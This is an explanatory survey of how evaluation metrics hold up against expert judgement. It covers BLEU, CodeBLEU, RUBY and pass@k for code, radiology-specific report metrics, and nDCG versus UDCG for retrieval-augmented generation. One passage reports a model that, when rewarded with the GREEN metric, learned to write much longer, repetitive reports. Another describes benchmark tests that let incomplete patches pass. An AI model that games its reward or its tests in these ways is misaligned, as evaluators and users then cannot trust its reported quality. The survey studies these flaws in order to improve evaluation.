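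Even in translation, the results varied a lot from year to year. At an annual conference that compares systems on news articles, the correlation for German to English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was -0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Only one of the 34 papers compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people did a task using the output, and it found low or negative correlations. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports BLEU as a quick check while developing a translation system, but not as the main evidence in a paper, and not outside translation.

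### Translating Java into C#

Companies often need the same software in two programming languages, and translating it from one to the other is called *code migration*. One early tool ran machine translation software on code, treating a program as a sequence of words. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) found no study of whether BLEU suited this task, so they carried one out.

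The study used 34,209 pairs of methods (named blocks of code) from nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C# by hand. The researchers ran several migration models on the Java versions and sampled 375 methods for each model. A developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared the outputs with the hand-written C# and graded them from 0, for a useless method, to 4, for one that did the same thing as the reference. Grades in between depended mostly on whether the developer would be willing to fix the code. Assigning all 2,250 grades took about 45 hours.

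BLEU's correlation with the grades was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for three models. The average, 0.583, is low on Reiter's scale. But these figures are for individual methods, and BLEU is also poor at comparing individual texts in translation, so they don't by themselves prove that BLEU works worse for code than for translation.

BLEU can score broken code higher than good code. In C#, a constructor (the method that sets up a new object) calls its parent class before the opening brace. One model put the brace in the middle of that call. The result did not compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673. Another output used an ordinary `for` loop where the reference used a `foreach` loop. The developer gave it the top grade, but its BLEU score was 0.4.

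Tran and colleagues also tested whether BLEU could compare models. They rearranged phrases in the most accurate tool's outputs, as Callison-Burch and colleagues had done with sentences, to create an artificial model with the same average BLEU. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human grade was 0.88 for the original and 0.62 for the rearranged version, much of which did something different or didn't compile. The test shows that equal BLEU scores don't guarantee equal quality, but because one of the models was artificial, it doesn't show how often BLEU misranks real ones.

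The researchers proposed a replacement called RUBY, which compares two programs using graphs of how the parts of each program depend on each other. If the output is too broken to build that graph, RUBY compares *syntax trees*, which show the grammatical structure of the code, and if that fails too, it compares the text. RUBY could build the graph for only 75 of the 375 outputs from the model that treats code as plain text. Its average correlation with the grades was 0.775, clearly better than BLEU's. However, a single developer had given all the grades, and the researchers designed RUBY after seeing which kinds of comparison correlated best with human grades.

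### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, kept BLEU and added three other scores to it:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}} .$$

The second term counts single tokens, weighting keywords such as `return` five times as heavily as other tokens. The third is the share of the reference's syntax tree that the candidate reproduces, ignoring names. The fourth compares the *data flow*, meaning which variables get their values from which others. The researchers first gave each of the four terms a weight of 0.25, then recommended 0.1 for each of the first two and 0.4 for each of the last two.

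In one of the paper's examples, a function should compute an average and return `y`, but the candidate returns `x`. The BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax trees are identical, so only the data flow differs. In another example, where only a variable is renamed, the syntax and data-flow terms are both 100, which raises the score from 76 under BLEU to 88. But the data-flow term would not detect the reversed comparison above, because `x > 0` and `x < 0` use the same variable in the same way.

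To validate the score, ten programmers graded the output of three or four systems on each of three tasks. The table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with their grades. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. "Exact match" is the share of outputs identical to the reference.

| Task | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Java | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.912 |
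| Java to C# | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Fixing bugs in Java | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.999 |

CodeBLEU correlated with human grades more strongly than BLEU did on all three tasks, but each correlation was computed from only three or four data points. Reiter's review excluded studies with fewer than five. BLEU's correlations were also high, but a high BLEU score doesn't necessarily indicate good code. On the bug-fixing task, all three systems had BLEU scores above 90, while their average grades were between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A buggy function usually differs from the corrected one in only a few tokens, so a model can score highly by changing almost nothing.

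### A test of six metrics

Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, tested BLEU, CodeBLEU, RUBY and three other text metrics on Python code, using two datasets. CoNaLa contains questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, mostly with one-line answers, and they ran five models on it. Each Hearthstone task requires a longer piece of code that implements a card from a computer game, and only two models were available. Programmers graded each snippet from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem) without knowing where it came from.

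Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers also made synthetic models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones from the pool. This gave 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone. For every pair, they used resampling to check whether the metric scores differed significantly and whether the human grades agreed. The table shows how often the metric and the human grades disagreed.

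| Metric | CoNaLa | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 33.6% |

The two metrics designed for code did no better overall than those from language processing. One reason may be that one-line programs have little structure to compare, but CodeBLEU had the highest disagreement of any metric on the longer Hearthstone programs. ChrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words, did best on CoNaLa, and the researchers recommended it as the standard text metric for code.

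BLEU also failed to separate two real models that programmers graded differently. Codex, a large model from OpenAI, and a much smaller model trained for CoNaLa both had BLEU scores of about 33 out of 100. On the same scale, the programmers' grades were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for the smaller model. Their ChrF scores were 42.8 and 32.7, respectively.

Papers in the field often claimed an improvement based on a BLEU difference of about one point. Evtikhiev and Sokolov advise claiming superiority only when the gap is at least five points on CoNaLa or two on Hearthstone. Their data suggest that even this is too lenient for BLEU. Its results differed from the programmers' assessments on 12% of the CoNaLa pairs with BLEU scores five to ten points apart, and on 27% of the Hearthstone pairs with scores at least four points apart. The Hearthstone figures deserve less weight because all 29 models are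 mixtures of two models of similar quality.

### Running the program

Unlike a translation, a program can be evaluated with a *unit test*, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Ren and colleagues knew of this approach but considered it impractical because each programming language needs its own compiler and set-up. Unit testing became the norm after Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They argued that human developers already judge code by whether it works, and wrote HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests.

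Their metric, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ programs sampled from the model passes all the tests for a problem. Generating just $k$ programs would give a noisy estimate, so they generated $n = 200$ per problem and counted the number $c$ that passed. The estimate, averaged over all problems, is

$$\text{pass@}k = E_{\text{problems}}\!\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

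The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. If two programs out of five pass, for example, three of the ten pairs contain no working program, so pass@2 is 0.7. A simpler estimate, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.64 here and is too low on average.

The choice of $k$ greatly affects the score. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66. Pass@10 is useful to someone who can test ten programs and keep one that works, but it overstates how well the model will do for a user who takes the first answer.

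The OpenAI researchers compared the BLEU scores of working and failing programs for the same problem. The failing programs, which behaved differently from the reference, often scored higher than the working ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. On the two tasks it plots, BLEU scores did not clearly separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

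There are still arguments for text metrics. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that someone has to write new tests for every language and type of task. If two weak models both fail every test, pass@k cannot show which one's code would be easier to repair. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on a system for writing code in several languages, keeps CodeBLEU because pass@1 is hard to interpret early in training, when few programs work. The researchers use CodeBLEU to see whether training is stable, but never to choose between models.

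### What passing the tests misses

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can work on existing software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model receives the code and the problem report and writes a patch. One set of tests then checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that everything else still works.

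Tests, like BLEU, can penalize good code for differing from a reference solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a task whose tests import a function by a name that the problem report never mentions. Many valid solutions fail because they don't use that name. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after an audit of the 731 public tasks, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 27% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 34%. Some tests required details that the instructions left out. Others checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.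 The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best model must have passed some of the broken tasks, since about 30% were broken and it passed 80%.

A project may reject even a patch that solves the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

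Maintainers also disagree with each other. When METR gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68. With this correction, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, rather than 35.

The review was stricter than usual because the models had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. It was more lenient about tests, since METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without them. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

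## BLEU in automatic radiology reports

Radiologists write a report on every scan they read, and researchers have long wanted programs that draft these reports from the image. They treated the task as image captioning, in which a model learns to describe a photograph by predicting, word by word, the caption a person wrote for it. Here the model gets an X-ray and predicts the radiologist's report. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) still uses "report", "description" and "caption" as alternative terms in its literature search. The data already existed, and one public collection, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, each with a report.

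The first studies of automatic radiology reports borrowed their scores from other language tasks, according to *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They used BLEU, a translation score that counts shared runs of words, and ROUGE, a summarisation score that mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the generated text. The usual version of ROUGE, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Word overlap is a reasonable score for captions, since many captioning datasets have several human captions per picture and a wrong word rarely does harm. It is less suitable for radiology, where a scan usually has only one reference report and a doctor acts on what the report says.

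Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tried adding a separate captioning task when training a radiology model, but left it out because it made no difference to the results (*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*).

### Which errors matter

A radiology report usually has a "findings" section, which describes what the scan shows, and an "impression", which gives the conclusions. The doctor who ordered the scan uses the report to choose a treatment or further tests. The worst errors are false findings, omissions, and findings with the wrong location or severity. A report can also be wrong about changes over time, for example by not mentioning that a patient's condition has worsened since the last scan.

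Statements that something is absent matter too. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" may be the most important sentence in the report.

Suppose the reference is "there is no pleural effusion or focal consolidation", meaning that there is no fluid around the lungs and no solid-looking patch in them (such a patch could be pneumonia). The table gives the BLEU scores of three candidates, along with the share of each candidate's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference.

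| Candidate | Matching runs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| there is a pleural effusion or focal consolidation | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.59 |
| no effusion or consolidation is seen | 5/6, 1/5, 0/4, 0/3 | 0 |
| the lungs are clear | 0/4, 0/3, 0/2, 0/1 | 0 |

The first candidate reverses the main finding by changing one word. The second means nearly the same as the reference but shares no three-word sequence with it. The third is also a normal way to describe such a chest, though strictly it covers only the lungs, not the fluid around them. The zeros matter less when researchers score a whole test set at once, but "no" still counts as just one word among many.

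### The ReXVal study

In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared automatic metrics with radiologists' judgement. Their data, published as the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, cover 50 chest X-ray studies, each with a reference report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates and marked each error as clinically significant or not. They also sorted the errors into six categories, the four kinds of wrong finding above and two for comparisons with earlier scans.

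According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, neither BLEU nor a score based on 14 disease labels aligned with the radiologists' assessments. BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so it can score "no evidence of collapsed lung" as similar to "no pneumothorax seen", an example from *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. RadGraph F1 compares the medical content of the reports.

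In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test how often a metric gives the higher score to the better of two reports on the same X-ray, meaning the one with fewer false findings and omissions. BLEU did so for 45.1% of pairs and ROUGE-L for 50.2%, no better than chance.

This result partly reflects how Yu and colleagues chose the candidates. These were real reports on other patients, retrieved from an archive because they scored highly on one of four metrics. BLEU was one of the four, so the report chosen for its BLEU score will nearly always outscore the others on BLEU, and it appears in three of the six pairs for each X-ray. The test therefore shows that picking the report with the highest BLEU score is a poor way to avoid errors. It is weaker evidence about how BLEU would rank ordinary AI-written drafts.

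### Comparing reports within and between patients

Xu and colleagues had three AI models each write a candidate for 208 reference texts, then asked radiologists to count the errors. A good metric would correlate negatively with the number of errors, because better reports have fewer of them. Across all 624 candidates, Kendall's correlation between BLEU and the number of significant errors was 0.034, which is not statistically significant. When they compared only candidates for the same study, the correlation was -0.153, which is statistically significant. If there were no ties, BLEU would have ranked about 58% of these pairs correctly.

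Both results can hold because patients differ. Here are four imaginary reports on two patients.

| Report | BLEU | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, first draft | 0.05 | 1 |
| Patient A, second draft | 0.10 | 0 |
| Patient B, first draft | 0.20 | 4 |
| Patient B, second draft | 0.30 | 3 |

For each patient, the draft with the higher BLEU score has fewer errors. But patient B has more medical problems, which leaves more room for error, and B's reports use more standard phrases, which raises their BLEU scores. In all four comparisons between a draft for A and a draft for B, the draft with the higher score therefore has more errors. Pooling the two patients' drafts makes a higher BLEU score look like a sign of a worse report.

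Pooling reports from different patients can also make a metric look more accurate than it is. In the ReXVal data, Schwartz and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with the radiologists rose from 45.1% to 70.7% when they compared reports across patients as well as within the same patient. Longer reports contained more errors, so a metric that tends to give long reports low scores looks accurate. Someone choosing between two models needs the within-patient comparison, since both models would describe the same scans.

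Xu and colleagues provide little evidence for BLEU. The correlation they report is weak, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.273 to -0.029. Only 89 of the 208 studies could contribute to it, compared with 188 for BERTScore, probably because BLEU is exactly zero for many short texts, which then can't be ranked against each other.

### Deliberate errors

In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on 70 reports that they rewrote with either dangerous errors or harmless changes. In one example, "irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (part of the left lung) becomes an 8-cm mass. In another, "new left retrocardiac opacity" becomes "new opacity behind the heart on the left side", which means the same. The BLEU formula gives 0.49 for the dangerous change and 0 for the harmless one. Li and colleagues concluded that existing metrics often miss significant errors and penalise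 harmless variation too much.

They also questioned ReXVal as a standard. For the candidates chosen by BLEU, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.55 for false findings but only 0.24 for wrong severity. For some kinds of insignificant error, it was about zero. Radiologists agree much better on the total number of errors, for which *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives a Kendall correlation of 0.81. ReXVal is therefore more reliable for the number of errors in a report than for their kind.

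### Metrics built for radiology

*RadGraph F1* uses a model to turn each report into a graph. Its nodes are body parts and observations, and its edges are relations between them, such as where an observation is located. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the metric as the average of two F1 scores, one for matching nodes and one for matching edges. Each observation is also labeled as present or absent, so changing "no" to "a" in the example above would remove the matches for both effusion and consolidation. Synonyms can still go unmatched, so Mall and colleagues add synonym matching and an explicit check for reversed findings to a later version of RadGraph.

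*RadCliQ*, a replacement for BLEU, predicts the number of errors from a weighted combination of BLEU itself, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity score from a disease-labelling model. The weights were fitted to the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal, so a good result on that dataset partly reflects this fitting. On the pooled reports of Xu and colleagues, RadCliQ had a correlation of -0.107 with significant errors, compared with -0.183 for GREEN.

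*GREEN* uses a language model to compare the two reports, list the errors in the six ReXVal categories and count the matching findings. *CRIMSON* also uses a language model, but takes the patient's circumstances into account and gives serious errors more weight. It scores only abnormal findings, so it would not penalize a draft for leaving out "no pulmonary embolism".

*RadMatch* uses a language model to split each report into single findings, including normal ones, and then pair those that concern the same thing. Fixed rules and the model then grade each pair for differences in ten attributes, such as side, size and certainty. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors. Because RadMatch stores each decision, a radiologist can check where an error came from. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but judged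 only 75 of the 100 errors it called significant to be significant.

*RadRef* scores a radiology report without a reference report. A model reads the images and estimates the probability $I$ that each of 69 possible findings is present. For each finding, a report scores $I - 0.75$ for asserting it, $0.25 - I$ for denying it and 0 for not mentioning it. In one case, the model gave pleural effusion a probability of 0.80, so the radiologist's report scored 0.05 for asserting it and an AI draft scored 0 for leaving it out. The draft also asserted a widening of the central chest, which had a probability of 0.36, and scored $-0.39$ for it. RadRef then weights the findings by their relevance to the reason for the scan and by the model's confidence. The final scores were 0.20 for the radiologist's report and 0.04 for the draft.

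This method can catch a finding that both the draft and the reference missed, but its accuracy depends on the image model. With a smaller model, its agreement with radiologists on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 43.3%. Even with the larger model, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored lower than an empty report, which scores zero.

The table shows the ReXVal results of Schwartz and colleagues, as the percentage of pairs on the same X-ray that each metric ranked correctly. It leaves out pairs to which a metric gave equal scores.

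| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| BERTScore | 56.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| BLEU | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |

Corbière and colleagues report Kendall correlations instead. On ReXVal, RadMatch reached 0.79, compared with published figures of 0.65 for CRIMSON and 0.63 for GREEN. On the reports of Xu and colleagues, it reached 0.52, more than twice the correlation of the best earlier metric. On a new set of chest and abdomen CT reports, its correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between two radiologists. The ReXVal figures are not comparable with those of Schwartz and colleagues, who obtained lower correlations of 0.48 for CRIMSON and 0.40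 for GREEN, probably because they compared reports within patients.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the language model rather than the design of the metric. When Corbière and colleagues directly asked the same model how many significant errors a report contained, the correlation was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on the CT reports. RadMatch's three steps make the count easier to check, but not clearly more accurate.

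The newer metrics have failures of their own. When another team used GREEN as a training reward, their model learned to write reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly by repeating itself. Schwartz and colleagues compared AI drafts with an empty report and found that the empty report scored better in 54.7% of cases under CRIMSON and 90.7% under BERTScore. Under BLEU it scored better in 1.0%, since an empty text has no words to match.

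According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, most studies now report some clinical metric as well as text overlap. BLEU remains common, though. *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection*, for example, describes a plan to evaluate the system's reports with BLEU and ROUGE alongside ratings by radiologists.

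### A dental study with better results for BLEU

*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link between text overlap and expert opinion. CBCTRepD is an AI system that drafts reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the teeth and jaws. Radiologists and dental clinicians ranked its drafts against reports by novice, intermediate and senior radiologists. The table gives the Spearman correlations of BLEU and ROUGE-L with the evaluators' assessments, with signs changed so that positive values mean agreement.

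| Assessment | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' preference | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Radiologists' preference | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Fewer omissions | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Fewer incorrect statements | 0.32 to 0.36 |

Wu and colleagues call the two scores useful proxies for preference and completeness in their results, but in their discussion they describe the link with clinicians' ratings as relatively weak. BLEU also overrated the AI system, whose drafts scored 0.30, above the intermediate radiologists' 0.23, even though radiologists rated them less useful in the clinic (2.91 compared with 2.42, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that the system's standard phrasing raised its score without making the findings correct. Callison-Burch and colleagues had seen a similar problem in translation, where BLEU was unreliable for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

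The choice of reports probably explains much of the difference from ReXVal. The dental reports ranged from novice work, with a BLEU score of 0.07, to senior work, with a score of 0.36, and such large differences in quality are easier to detect. They also came from a single hospital, where good reports may share a house style. In ReXVal, every candidate had already scored highly on some metric, so there was less variation for BLEU to detect.

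BLEU tracked omissions better than incorrect statements in the dental study, and a smaller experiment by Schwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern. Two radiologists marked the errors in 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports. When judging which of two reports had fewer omissions, BLEU agreed with one radiologist in 63.4% of cases and with the other in 53.5%, about as often as CRIMSON (63.1% and 49.2%). For false findings, CRIMSON reached about 76% agreement with both radiologists, while BLEU reached 47.4% with one and 62.7% with the other. A report with omissions has fewer words to match, but a false finding may differ from a true one by a single word.

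BLEU may also work better on short phrases than on whole reports. In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models extract the location of each finding and any recommended follow-up, then compared these phrases with versions corrected by experts. BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the experts' ratings and ROUGE-L had 0.98, but each correlation is based on only four data points.

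Wu and colleagues could help settle the question by recalculating the correlations in the dental data within each patient and without the novice reports, to see whether BLEU can separate reports of similar quality. They could also ask radiologists from another hospital to rewrite correct reports in their own style. If the BLEU scores fell sharply while the clinicians' ratings stayed the same, much of the original correlation would have come from the house style.

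## Search-ranking scores when the reader is a language model

BLEU had problems when researchers applied it to new kinds of text, but a search score can have problems even with the same documents and search method if the reader changes. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system fetches passages related to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Chatbots that look things up on the web work this way. The user reads the answer and may never open the passages, yet researchers often judge the search step by scores designed for a person looking down a page of results. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, found 24 papers on evaluating this step, eight of which used one or both of the ranking scores described below.

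### nDCG and the person who stops reading

*Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) gives each relevant passage credit that shrinks with its rank. *CAR* (2026), a paper on reordering search results for language models, uses this version:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k} .$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the passage at rank $i$, $k$ is the number of passages counted, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. Suppose someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the search returns five passages, each either relevant (1) or not (0).

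| Rank | Passage | Relevance | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birth date of Lincoln's son Robert | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Lincoln's birth date | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | History of the Lincoln Memorial | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Lincoln's election in 1860 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | Biography with Lincoln's birth date | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The credits add up to 1.02. If no other passage in the collection is relevant, the best order puts these two first, for a total of 1.63, so nDCG is 1.02/1.63, or 0.62. *Mean reciprocal rank* is simpler. It takes one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage for each question, which is 1/2 here, and averages this over many questions.

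The weights describe a person who starts at the top and stops at some point. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), a paper on fairness in rankings, sets each weight equal to the probability that a user looks at that position. On this reading, 39% of users get as far as the fifth result. The discount makes sense for them, since a relevant passage is no use to someone who never reaches it. (Search companies also infer relevance from clicks, which has problems of its own.)

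### Two mismatches

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) argues that nDCG and similar scores are poorly suited to rankings read by a language model, for two reasons. The first is that a model takes in all the passages together, in one prompt. Reversing the list above raises nDCG from 0.62 to 0.88, although the model still gets the same five passages.

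A passage's position does have some effect on how well models use it. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) moved one relevant passage through a list of five in which the other four were unlikely to mislead the model. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered correctly.

| Rank of the relevant passage | nDCG | Correct answers |
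|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80.8% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 79.0% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 79.9% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 82.7% |

The model did best with the passage in last place, where nDCG is lowest.

The second mismatch concerns passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. A person looking for Lincoln's birth date skips a passage about his son, but a model may answer with the son's birth year, 1843. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), which uses this example, gives a model a single irrelevant passage and asks it to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The *distracting effect* is the probability that the model answers anyway. The paper tests passages on related topics, as well as passages that present a wrong answer as a hypothetical, a common misconception or a possibility.

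nDCG gives all irrelevant passages the same zero. Trappolini and colleagues gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. When the irrelevant passages had a distracting effect above 0.8 instead of below 0.2, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, with no change in nDCG.

Better search can make this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages returned by stronger search systems were more distracting, and that the most distracting ones tended to rank near the top. They suggest that passages that mislead the search system are also more likely to mislead the model. In the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results.

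### UDCG

Trappolini and colleagues propose a replacement called UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain). It starts from the same test with a single passage. The utility $u$ of a passage is the probability that the model answers from it, with a plus sign if the passage is relevant and a minus sign if it isn't. For $k$ passages,

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R - \gamma D}{k}\right),$$

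where $R$ is the total utility of the relevant passages and $D$ is the total distracting effect of the irrelevant ones. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so a distracting passage takes away a third as much as an equally convincing relevant passage adds.

In the Lincoln example, suppose the model would answer with probability 0.9 from each relevant passage, 0.8 from the one about Robert and 0.1 from each of the other two. Then $R$ is 1.8 and $D$ is 1.0, so the value in brackets is (1.8 − 1.0/3)/5 = 0.293 and UDCG is 0.573. Swapping the passage about Robert for one with a distracting effect of 0.1 raises UDCG to 0.584 and leaves nDCG at 0.62. The change looks small partly because UDCG can only range from 0.42 to 0.73 when γ is 1/3, but the narrow range doesn't affect how UDCG ranks lists.

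The researchers tested the score on five datasets of factual questions, one of them biomedical, using six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew ten sets of five passages at random from the top 25 search results and had each model answer from every set. They ranked the ten sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers, and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and each score.

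They report correlations up to 36% higher than nDCG's. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set, the correlation in their results rises from 0.54 to 0.64, or about 18%. Their results on Natural Questions, one of the five sets, show where the gain comes from. The correlations below are averages over the six models.

| Score | Change from the row above | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
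| nDCG | | 0.52 |
| Precision (share of passages that are relevant) | No position discount | 0.55 |
| UDCG without distraction | Counts how readily the model uses each relevant passage | 0.58 |
| UDCG | Subtracts for distracting passages | 0.61 |
| UDCG with learned weights | Separate weights for each position | 0.61 |

The first three changes add about 0.03 each. Learning the model's position preferences adds almost nothing, which suggests that dropping the discount is better than designing a new one for models.

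UDCG has an advantage in this test because it uses the behaviour of the same model whose answers it predicts. It also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The test used only English questions with short, checkable answers. But choosing passages by their utility scores also reduced errors. When the researchers picked the best five of the 25 passages by utility instead of relevance labels, the largest model's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%. Most of this drop came from the model declining to answer more often, since its correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%.

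### Does rank still matter?

Cuconasu and colleagues also gave models the top five passages from a real search, in the original order, reversed, shuffled, or arranged to suit the model's preferred positions. With the best search system, the largest model's accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no arrangement differed significantly from shuffling. They attribute this to relevant and distracting passages both appearing near the top of real results, so a preferred position increases the influence of both.

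Rank still determines which passages the model receives. If it receives only the top five, the sixth is left out. A score that ignores order within the list works well if this cutoff is known, but programs differ in how many results they use.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) found a case where a rank-discounted score did best. They combined 15 search set-ups with several programs that write cited reports, and measured how many of the required facts each report covered. Two of their search scores are based on the same facts. *Subtopic recall* is the share of the facts found anywhere in the top 20 results. *α-nDCG* gives less credit to lower-ranked documents and to facts that a higher-ranked document already contains. The table shows Pearson correlations between the search scores and report coverage for a program that searches once and then writes.

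| Search score | 19 detailed report requests | 55 short questions |
|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary nDCG | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Ordinary nDCG did badly on the detailed requests because it gives credit for each relevant document, even if ten of them contain the same fact. Samuel and colleagues think α-nDCG did better than subtopic recall because the programs all take documents from the top of the list, though they use them in different ways. If so, the discount accounts for uncertainty about how far down the list a program will go, much as it does for a person.

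The choice of score mattered less for comparing whole search set-ups. When the researchers averaged each set-up's results over all the detailed requests, the correlation was 0.85 for ordinary nDCG and 0.81 for α-nDCG. Both correlations were below 0.3 for a program that searches again whenever it notices a gap, since such a program can make up for a poor search with better queries. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that this kind of program can read all hundred results or rephrase a query dozens of times, since it is limited by the cost of processing the text rather than by a reader's patience.

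### Newer models and distracting passages

In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, Dallaire (2025) accepts the argument about position but leaves distraction out of the main score, RA-nWG@K. The score ignores order. It adds up weights for the top K passages, each graded from 1 to 5, and divides by the total for the best possible set of K passages. Passages graded 3 or 4 count for more when they are rare compared with grade 5, but never for more than a grade-5 passage. Dallaire leaves out a penalty for distraction because newer models may resist it, which he presents as a hypothesis still to be tested. For easily misled models, he recommends reporting the share of poor passages separately.

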